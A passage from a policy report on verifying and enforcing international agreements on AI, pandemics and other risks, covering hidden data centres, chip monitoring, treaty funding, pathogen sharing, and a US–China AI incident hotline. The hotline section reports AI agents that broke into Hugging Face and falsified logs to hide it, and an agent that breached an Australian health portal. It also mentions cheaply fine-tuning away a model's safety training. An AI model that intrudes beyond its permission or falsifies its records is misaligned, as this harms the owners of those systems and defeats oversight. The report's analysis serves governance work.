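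Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way to find secret projects, which fits the Pasechnik case. For declared companies, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether it had found forbidden research, so inspectors wouldn't see the company's secrets. This is an attractive answer to the American objection of 2001, but both sides would have to trust the AI system.

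His main worry is secret data centres, and it grows as AI takes over more of the research. Today a secret project needs both chips and scientists with the relevant skills, of whom there are perhaps tens of thousands in the world. If AI systems could do the scientists' work, the project would need only the chips, and far fewer people might report it. An agreement made before then would be easier to verify.

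Scher warns that governments could use the measures to spy on people, suppress legitimate research or persecute opponents. This risk is small for a whistleblower channel but large for monitoring researchers' computers or everything that people ask an AI model. Scher also remains uncertain how easy it would be to verify an agreement.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about secret data centres by examining hardware verification. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. They divide verification into making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. Most of the detail in the proposals concerns monitored chips, which inspectors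 could switch off as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first if dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Detection gets much worse below that size, and a state might be able to hide even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the others are probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

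Whether satellites are good enough depends on the rule. Four of the eight proposals limit training to between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a data centre with 10,000 of them would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. Satellites might therefore be adequate for the highest limit, since a hidden site would have to be much larger or run for years to exceed it. They would be of little help with the lowest. The proposal with that limit also calls for monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which is about 1/600 of what satellites can reliably find.

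The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out law and politics, including how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. But if every new chip were monitored, inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

### Which hardware methods exist today

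Many proposals assume that chips will report their own activity. Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, assessed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

| Readiness | Methods | Stated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspections of data centres; cloud companies' billing records; rough monitoring of electricity use; export controls | Inspections are labour-intensive; billing records miss privately owned chips; electricity use alone doesn't show what a computer is doing |
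| Near term | A registry of chips; software that checks a chip's location; identity checks on cloud customers | Companies and countries would have to share their records |
| Needs research | Counters on the chip that measure its use; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; remote off-switches | No version is ready for use against a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve | Nobody has built a prototype |

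Some available tools work well when the parties cooperate. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work. Nvidia's H100 can already verify some of the work done on it, but this doesn't yet work across the hundreds or thousands of chips used to train a leading model. Ansari thinks the main objection to off-switches is political, since few states would buy chips that a rival could turn off.

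Ansari cites an estimate that the on-chip methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In those five and a half to eight years, more countries may become able to make advanced chips, which would make the supply chain harder to monitor. It may be enough for tampering to leave a trace that inspectors can find, as with the IAEA's seals, so he doesn't think the hardware has to be tamper-proof.

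Inspectors could start work in declared data centres without waiting for any of this. They could count the chips, seal the ones that are switched off and compare the electricity bills with what the operator had reported. They would check only what the state had chosen to show them, as the inspectors at Tuwaitha did before 1991.

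## Paying for an agreement and winning poorer states' consent

States that make an agreement have to fund the body that runs it, including the salaries of inspectors who count chips or nuclear material. They usually also have to offer something to states that did little to create the risk. A country with no vaccine makers or AI laboratories gains some safety from an agreement, but it may take on duties it can't easily afford. The running costs are small, though states often pay them late. The offer to poorer states is much harder to agree on, and disagreement about it has kept the Pandemic Agreement from taking effect.

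### What the treaty bodies cost

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW (2025), has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, roughly one euro cent per person in the world. About €33 million of it is for verification. The OPCW's 193 members owe €80 million of the budget in dues, which follow the UN's scale and so depend mainly on national income. The United States owes about 22% of the dues, or €17.6 million, and the poorest members owe around €800 each.

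| Body | Members | Staff | Yearly budget | Average per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | 193 | About 500 in 2019 | €82.9 million in 2026 | About €415,000 in dues |
| Support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention | 189 | Three in 2019; states agreed to a fourth post in 2022 | About $1.4 million around 2019, including meetings | About $7,500 |
| IAEA | About 180 | About 2,500 | Over €400 million in the mid-2020s, plus donations | Over €2.2 million |
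| UN AI panel | None; it is not a treaty body | 40 part-time experts, with help from the UN Secretariat | No dues of its own | Not applicable |

The IAEA's figure overstates the cost of inspections, since the agency also promotes nuclear medicine, nuclear safety and much else. Money can't be the main reason states have no inspectors for biological weapons, since a body the size of the OPCW would cost most governments less than a single embassy.

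Yet governments are slow to pay even these sums. When the OPCW's members adopted the 2026 budget, 32 of them were behind on their dues. Late dues can be useless for that year's work, and the organisation has to cover the gap from a reserve. Members have also long preferred "zero nominal growth", a budget that stays the same in euros whatever happens to prices. The Trench's *OPCW* quotes the organisation's head, Fernando Arias, as saying in 2021 that a decade of inflation had made this unworkable. Members then passed a somewhat larger budget by 102 votes to 12. The 2026 budget is about 18% above the 2019 figure, but euro-area prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2019.

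The shortfall directly affects verification. The OPCW plans 210 inspections of the chemical industry in 2026. India noted in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that 241 a year had been normal before COVID-19, and asked the organisation to return to that number in 2027. A 13% cut probably won't let anyone build a chemical arsenal unnoticed, but it shows that a treaty can weaken even if no state breaks it.

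The UN has worse financial problems. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the General Assembly approved $270 million less for the Secretariat than in 2025, and largely followed a plan to cut almost 19% of its posts. The OPCW and the IAEA bill their own members, so these cuts don't affect them directly. The AI panel is more exposed because it relies on Secretariat staff. The biological weapons unit is partly exposed because it is in the UN's disarmament office, though the convention's parties pay for it.

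Unpaid dues can halt international talks on a dangerous technology. In 2017 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to cancel the first meeting of their expert group on autonomous weapons because several states hadn't paid. A new body would benefit from a large reserve and a budget that rises with inflation.

### What the Pandemic Agreement offers

Laboratories can't design a vaccine against a new virus until they have a sample of it or its genetic sequence. Outbreaks often begin in countries that make few vaccines, so these countries have something that drug companies need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's laboratories after learning that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians could probably never have afforded. States settled that dispute in 2011 with an arrangement for influenza.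 Vaccine makers that receive flu samples through WHO sign contracts promising WHO a share of what they produce in a pandemic.

The arrangement covered only influenza, so it didn't apply to COVID-19. By the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of vaccine, while most people in rich countries had.

The Pandemic Agreement would extend the exchange to other pathogens. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, participating manufacturers would aim to provide 20% of their production during a pandemic to WHO for distribution, at least half of it free and the rest at affordable prices. This is a real concession, but low-income and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half of the world's population.

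A fixed share of production was one of developing countries' main requests (*Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, 2025). They did less well on other points. The last dispute was over whether companies should have to share their manufacturing technology, and negotiators settled it after working for more than 24 hours without a break. The Lowy Institute describes the resulting commitments as discretionary. Poorer states also asked for money to carry out new outbreak-monitoring duties, but GHTC (2025), a coalition that promotes health research, says the text never fully addressed this request.

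The agreement leaves the details of this exchange to its unfinished annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. After states adopt the annex, 60 of them must ratify the agreement before it enters into force, according to MyJoyOnline. If a pandemic comes first, the agreement will not bind states, because the WHO resolution that adopted it only urges them to act on its provisions voluntarily.

### What each side wants from the annex

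Developing countries want users of pathogen samples and data to register and sign enforceable contracts with WHO. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* lists the terms they hope for, including reserved supplies of vaccines and drugs in an emergency, licences for other manufacturers, and payments linked to company revenue. More than 80 states proposed standard contracts in December 2025. Their main argument is about fairness. Zimbabwe, speaking for the African group, said that "charity is not equity", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Countries Criticise 'Inadequate' Pathogen-Sharing Draft Annex at Start of Text-Based Talks*. Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* that the annex can't oblige states to share pathogens while leaving companies free to decide whether to join.

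The EU, Britain, Japan and other developed countries want samples and data to move quickly, with as few conditions as possible. Some of their proposals would let people download genetic sequences anonymously. They worry that contracts covering every user from the earliest stage of research would slow science and burden small companies. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), an analysis for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, reports a further concern that strict terms would lead companies and scientists to get their material elsewhere. These countries also have drug industries to protect, but the concern could still be right, because a virus that has spread to 50 countries can be sampled in any of them.

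In July 2026 each side presented a model of its own.

| Question | African group's "federated" model | EU's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the samples and data? | The countries or regions that supply them | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| What does a manufacturer have to sign? | An access agreement with the country or regional hub, and a benefit-sharing agreement with WHO | Binding contracts for some uses, with voluntary commitments for others |
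| Can countries share outside the system? | The group objects to parallel channels | Yes, on terms they agree with the recipient |
| Main weakness | More paperwork before research can start | Companies may get what they need without owing anything |

The models are more similar than the dispute suggests. Buder notes that both would use a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO and give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it. But Algeria, speaking for the African group, said that parallel channels could preserve the system that had failed during COVID-19 (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing*).

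### Nine rounds without an annex

The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and on 22 May WHO's assembly gave them another year. It also told them to prepare "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which Buder thinks leaves less room for purely voluntary promises. The July round produced the two models but no agreement on either. In September delegates discussed narrower questions, such as which pathogens the annex should cover. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) found no consensus but a calm atmosphere and some convergence. Ramakrishnan was writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries.

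The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the co-chairs saw significant progress on access and benefits, and that states plan three more rounds between January and March 2027. They still hope to finish by the assembly in May. Even if they do, the United States, which has left WHO and has the world's largest drug market, would be outside the agreement.

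Developing countries have the stronger argument about contracts, because a promise made before a pandemic is unreliable once every government wants the same doses. But a contract with a manufacturer may not be enough either, because the manufacturer's government can still block exports. India, which is now among the states asking for enforceable benefits, stopped most exports of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 during a severe wave of its own, and the programme that supplied poorer countries lost its main source for months.

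### Whether access is the right thing to trade

James Love, of the research and advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, thinks the exchange itself is badly designed. He argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that samples give poorer countries little leverage because companies can get them elsewhere. Tracing which sequence went into which product may also be impossible in practice. He would exempt research and impose the duty to share when a company seeks government authorisation for a product or tries to sell it, since no manufacturer can avoid that step.

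This would be easier to enforce, and scientists would not have to sign anything. But governments with large markets have the most leverage over manufacturers, and many of them now resist strong obligations. Poorer states would give up their own weak bargaining position and rely on the stronger position of those governments.

The Cali Fund for genetic data, which states launched in 2025 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, gives both sides some evidence. It asks large companies in industries that profit from genetic data to pay a suggested 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue, according to the Convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. Payment is voluntary, and the fund doesn't try to trace sequences. States expected about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588 in total, all from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's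 *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

That is strong evidence against relying on goodwill. Some companies might pay under clearer rules, since companies say they want certificates that would protect them from further claims. But states have put off the main decisions until 2028. The experience also supports Love's doubts about tracing. Only 16% of the sequences in the three main public databases list a country of origin, and users download from those databases 34 million times a year.

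### Why the ozone fund worked

States have successfully paid poorer countries to join an agreement before. When states adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, industrialised countries had made most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first. Both expected to build many refrigerators, and using the old chemicals in them could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

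The protocol already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but they also wanted money. In London in June 1990 the parties set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. The United States had opposed the fund until shortly before the meeting. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund pays the extra cost of doing without the harmful chemicals. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with the old technology and $12 million with the new one, the fund could pay the $2 million difference. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and neither group can outvote the other. To avoid rewarding countries for building dirty factories, the committee decided not to pay to convert any that opened after July 1995.

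Rich countries have contributed more than $4 billion to the fund since 1991, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Developing countries had ended nearly all their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by 2010. But in 2018 scientists detected new emissions of one CFC and later traced much of them to eastern China, though the fund had paid China to end production. The emissions fell again after the discovery.

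The fund's effect is hard to separate from that of the protocol's trade rules, which barred parties from trading in the chemicals with countries that had not joined. Still, the fund had several advantages that the pandemic annex lacks.

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Pandemic annex |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Rich governments | Mostly manufacturers |
| Size of the bill | Engineers could estimate it factory by factory | Nobody knows until a pandemic begins |
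| When it falls due | Over many years, on a schedule | Mostly in an emergency, when donors want the same goods |
| What poorer states can withhold | Their own future restraint, which has no substitute | Samples that companies may find elsewhere |

The last row probably matters most. Rich countries couldn't protect their own citizens from ultraviolet light without China and India, so the fund bought those countries' cooperation rather than giving them aid. Rich countries also depend on poorer ones to report outbreaks, but they need only one country to provide a virus sample.

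### What poorer states want from AI

In AI talks, developing countries have mostly asked for access. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese proposal, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, that called for help with training, infrastructure and technology. An agreement that only limited the most advanced systems would protect these countries from a danger many of them consider remote, and might leave them further behind.

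Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with the chips needed for AI, according to a survey cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). The United States and China together have nearly as many of these centres as the rest of the world. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that "open-weight" models, which developers publish for anyone to download, are therefore one of the few ways for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. Smaller versions run on ordinary computers. If governments restrict these models and offer nothing instead, he expects users to turn to smuggled chips, unsupervised software and foreign providers.

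But users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for under $0.20. He correctly notes that this also worked on a closed model, so restricting downloads doesn't solve the problem. Still, the company that runs a closed model can inspect what customers do with it and cut them off, while nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

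Gomes would make openness safer by building checks into the chips that run the models. This might work eventually, but the methods aren't ready, and millions of existing computers would lack them. They offer no protection today against the misuse of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

Shared dual-use technology has been misused before. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty at least requires inspections in return for the help it promises.

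For AI, the closest equivalent would be to give poorer countries subsidised access to advanced models in monitored data centres, and to publish only models that testing has shown to be fairly harmless. Governments could also share what AI produces, such as new medicines or tools for defending computer networks, which is safer than sharing the models themselves. All of these measures carry some risk, because a customer may misuse even monitored access.

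Rich countries may come to have reason to pay poorer states, even if they see little now because most of those states couldn't build an advanced model. As chips become cheaper and more widespread, a country outside the agreement could invite in developers who want to escape the agreement's rules. It would then be worth paying that country for its restraint, as it was with China and India in 1990. The offer would be cheaper if rich countries made it before those developers had built a data centre there.

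Poorer states could fairly object to monitored access because the country hosting the data centre could cut them off in a political dispute. The IAEA has partly addressed a similar risk for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their normal supply for reasons unrelated to safety or commerce. An international body could hold a reserve of computing power on similar terms. But countries with enrichment plants kept them after the fuel bank opened, so a computing reserve might reassure states that have no AI industry without persuading any state to give one up.

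## Preparing for an emergency: hotlines, alerts and crisis plans

States that won't limit a dangerous technology may still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong with it. A warning may stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack and striking back. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline for this purpose in 1963, when neither had accepted any limit on its nuclear arsenal. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI.

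A warning channel costs little money, and neither side has to give up a weapon or fall behind in a race. Free-riding is hardly a problem, because most of the benefit goes to the two states that run the channel. A government whose missile or AI agent has gone astray has a strong interest in telling its rival.

Some people think hotlines and alerts can do harm. Chinese strategists have compared American proposals for military hotlines to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, since a government may take bigger risks if it expects to be able to explain itself afterwards. A warning also reveals that the sender has lost control of something, and perhaps what that thing can do. The seat-belt argument would be strongest if a hotline replaced a limit that states would otherwise have accepted. That didn't happen in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the partial test ban less than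 seven weeks after their hotline agreement.

### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis, on 26 October 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba if President Kennedy promised not to invade. The American embassy in Moscow received his letter in the late afternoon. Staff had to translate, encrypt and send it in sections, so Washington didn't have the whole text until almost 12 hours later. Before Kennedy answered, Khrushchev sent a tougher letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev finally accepted a settlement, he had his reply read out on Moscow radio because that was faster.

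On 27 October an American spy plane lost its way near the North Pole and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off to protect it. The next day Khrushchev pointed out to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the spy plane for a bomber.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because a leader could mishear a spoken message or answer it too hastily. Each side wrote in its own language. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, and each government promised to deliver any real message promptly to its leader.

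Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake, American aircraft flew towards the ship from a carrier in the Mediterranean. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin could partly check this because Soviet warships were shadowing the American fleet.

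The 1963 agreement said only that the hotline was for emergencies. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also agreed to do so if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and the detection could create such a risk. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres to exchange notifications.

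This history suggests that a working channel needs four things. The two sides need to agree on what counts as an incident and have a duty, or at least a habit, of reporting it. Specific people need to staff both ends, and the side receiving a warning needs a way to tell an accident from an attack.

A government can refuse to talk during a crisis even if it has agreed to a hotline. The United States and China agreed on a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his counterpart, and China declined.

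### The US–China agreement on AI incidents

The agreement followed two incidents described by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster: nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a discussion of AI in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations.

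President Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published their accounts when the visit ended on 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the American account. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* and the Indian newspaper Mint quote the Chinese foreign ministry.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
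|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" and suggests further discussion |

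Both governments evidently meant the same technology, so the different names probably don't matter much in practice. But the White House said China had agreed to wording that Beijing didn't confirm, which is a reason to be careful with later American accounts of what Xi accepted.

Neither side defined what counts as an incident. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, she referred him to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

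In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. They made no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

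### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, the second and final day of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Days earlier, the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

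The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that humans should always be involved, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, and didn't mention limits on military systems.

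Even if Bessent described the conversation accurately, officers in either country have no text to follow, and the other government has none to cite if they ignore the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the White House put it in writing.

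Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. An officer who approves a recommendation every few seconds has little control over the decisions.

*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November. No other report seems to confirm the date, and neither government appears to have published a result by early December. On 3 December, Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for closer coordination on AI safety, the newspaper reported. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

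### How the AI channel compares with the hotline

By the standard of the Washington–Moscow line, the AI channel is still mostly a plan.

| What a channel needs | Washington and Moscow | Washington and Beijing on AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of an incident | "Emergency" in 1963; specific nuclear incidents from 1971 | None published |
| A duty or habit of notifying | Hourly tests from 1963; a duty from 1971 | An agreement to have a channel; no published duty or tests |
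| People at both ends | Operators on duty day and night | Bessent and He lead the talks; nobody publicly named to staff the channel |
| A way to tell an accident from an attack | Some means of observing the other side's forces | None published |

Analysts have suggested several definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warnings but many more of them. It would also cover deliberate operations by either country's intelligence services that use AI agents, which neither government is going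 to report. Chan's version would avoid most of that problem, but the warning might come after people had died.

A duty to notify would also depend on companies. Triolo points out that each government would first have to require its AI developers to report serious incidents. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and the company found out on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government would have had nothing to report until a week after the attack ended, even with a fast hotline. Slow transmission delayed messages in 1962, but with AI agents it may take longer to discover an incident than to send a message about it.

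EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the institutes that already test AI models. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The technical staff would therefore need a way to reach the president's office, which the head of a trade delegation may have but a testing institute normally doesn't.

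Telling an accident from an attack is probably the hardest of the four needs to meet. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, considers a hotline "a step in the right direction". But he thinks it's unclear how one government could show that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in the other country. A message alone proves little because an attacker could send the same one.

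Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials find American AI agents in a power grid and put the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. If an innocent government would send this message 90% of the time and an attacker would send it 60% of the time, the officials should lower their estimate only to about 14%. Suppose Washington also hands over the agents' records and helps to shut them down. If an innocent government would do all this 70% of the time and an attacker only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall below 2%.

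The channel would therefore have to carry evidence and offers of help as well as messages. Governments and companies will resist sharing the records because they could reveal how a model works, and Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The records may also be wrong, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

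Even analysts who favour the channel expect little from it soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September results, but he thought talks could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied if the two governments began by comparing their views of those risks.

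These are reasonable expectations, since Washington and Moscow took eight years to get from a hotline to a defined duty. But the AI talks are also vulnerable because they are part of the trade negotiations. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a government angry about tariffs or chips could suspend the AI talks too. Similarly, in August 2022 China cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks with the United States after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan.

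### The health alert system and its record in 2020

A hotline between two capitals also does not directly help other countries. An American company's agent entered Australia's health data portal, but Australia is not connected to the hotline. WHO's International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, provide a warning system for almost every country.

On paper, the regulations meet most of the four needs. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: its effect on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. A few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza, always require notification. Every state must have an office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO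 can also follow up on rumours and ask a state to confirm them, but it can't send investigators without the state's permission.

A committee of experts then advises WHO's Director-General, who decides whether to declare an international emergency. The regulations don't give the committee a numerical threshold like the one for asteroids. The recommendations that accompany a declaration don't bind states.

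The outbreak in Wuhan was the alert system's most important test. On 31 December 2019 WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia from a notice on the website of the city's health commission and from a post on a disease-tracking service. It asked China for information on 1 January and received details of 44 cases two days later. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January but officials withheld it for more than a week. A Chinese team published the sequence on 11 January without official permission. China publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

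WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether the outbreak was an international emergency, and the Director-General waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, when fewer than 100 cases were known outside China. An independent panel that WHO's members had asked for concluded in 2021 that he could have declared it a week earlier.

The panel also found that many governments did too little after the declaration, and called February 2020 a lost month. By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, it had counted more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. A faster alert would have helped, but only where governments were ready to act on it. Several Asian governments that remembered the SARS outbreak of 2003 had begun testing people and tracing their contacts in January.

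States also have a reason to report late. South Africa promptly told the world about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa. WHO had advised against such bans, and South Africa complained that other countries were punishing it for good science. Governments that closed their borders could reply that they had to protect their people before they knew how dangerous the variant was. They may be right in a single case, but such bans give the next country a reason to delay reporting. An AI incident channel could have the same problem if other countries imposed sanctions on the first government to report an escaped agent.

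Amendments to the International Health Regulations, in force since September 2025, added a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments. The amended regulations still don't let WHO enter a country uninvited, and neither would the Pandemic Agreement.

### The UN's emergency platform

WHO's system covers threats to health, and no comparable system exists for a disaster that begins in computer networks or affects many sectors at once. Guterres proposed the Emergency Platform in 2021 to fill this gap, and explained in March 2023 how it would work. The General Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate the platform whenever a "complex global shock" was severe and widespread enough. He would consult states first but wouldn't need a vote. The platform would then bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks,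 companies and others for a limited period. His examples of such shocks included a pandemic, an event involving a dangerous biological agent, a major failure of the internet and something nobody had foreseen.

Supporters argued that the UN loses weeks at the start of each crisis deciding who should meet. Some member states feared that a Secretary-General with this authority could declare an emergency over their objections, interfere in their affairs and duplicate the work of existing bodies. They also asked who would decide whether a shock was big enough. Guterres hadn't offered a numerical threshold, and it's hard to see how one could cover both a pandemic and an internet failure.

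In the 2024 Pact for the Future, states largely sided with the critics and didn't give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate an emergency platform. They affirmed his role in bringing them together during a crisis and asked him to consider, in consultation with them, ways to improve the UN's response "within existing authorities". They also specified that an armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock. A nuclear war might qualify through its effects on food and trade, but convening states at that point would be of limited use.

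The UN Secretary-General can already take some action without a new mandate, as António Guterres did in March 2022, when he set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance after Russia invaded Ukraine. The group's work contributed to an agreement that July that let Ukraine export food through the Black Sea. Ukraine shipped nearly 33 million tonnes of grain and other food under the agreement before Russia withdrew a year later. But that crisis developed over months, and it was clear which governments had to cooperate.

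An escaped AI agent could spread through several countries in hours, and the affected governments might not yet know whose agent it was. The UN Secretary-General could prepare for this without new powers by inviting governments and AI developers to rehearse such an incident. In a simple exercise, officials in each participating country would receive a description of an intrusion at nine in the morning and have until noon to reach someone at the right company and in the right government.

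## Enforcing an agreement and surviving withdrawals

Unlike a government that has had an accident, which usually wants help containing it, a government that deliberately breaks an agreement or announces its withdrawal has already decided to accept the other parties' anger. The other parties can take the matter to the UN Security Council, cut off trade or aid, resume whatever they gave up under the agreement, or, in extreme cases, use force. All of these responses also have drawbacks for the states that use them, so a state thinking of cheating may doubt that the others will follow through.

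### Going to the Security Council

The IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council for violating safeguards, but the veto protects the five permanent members and often their allies.

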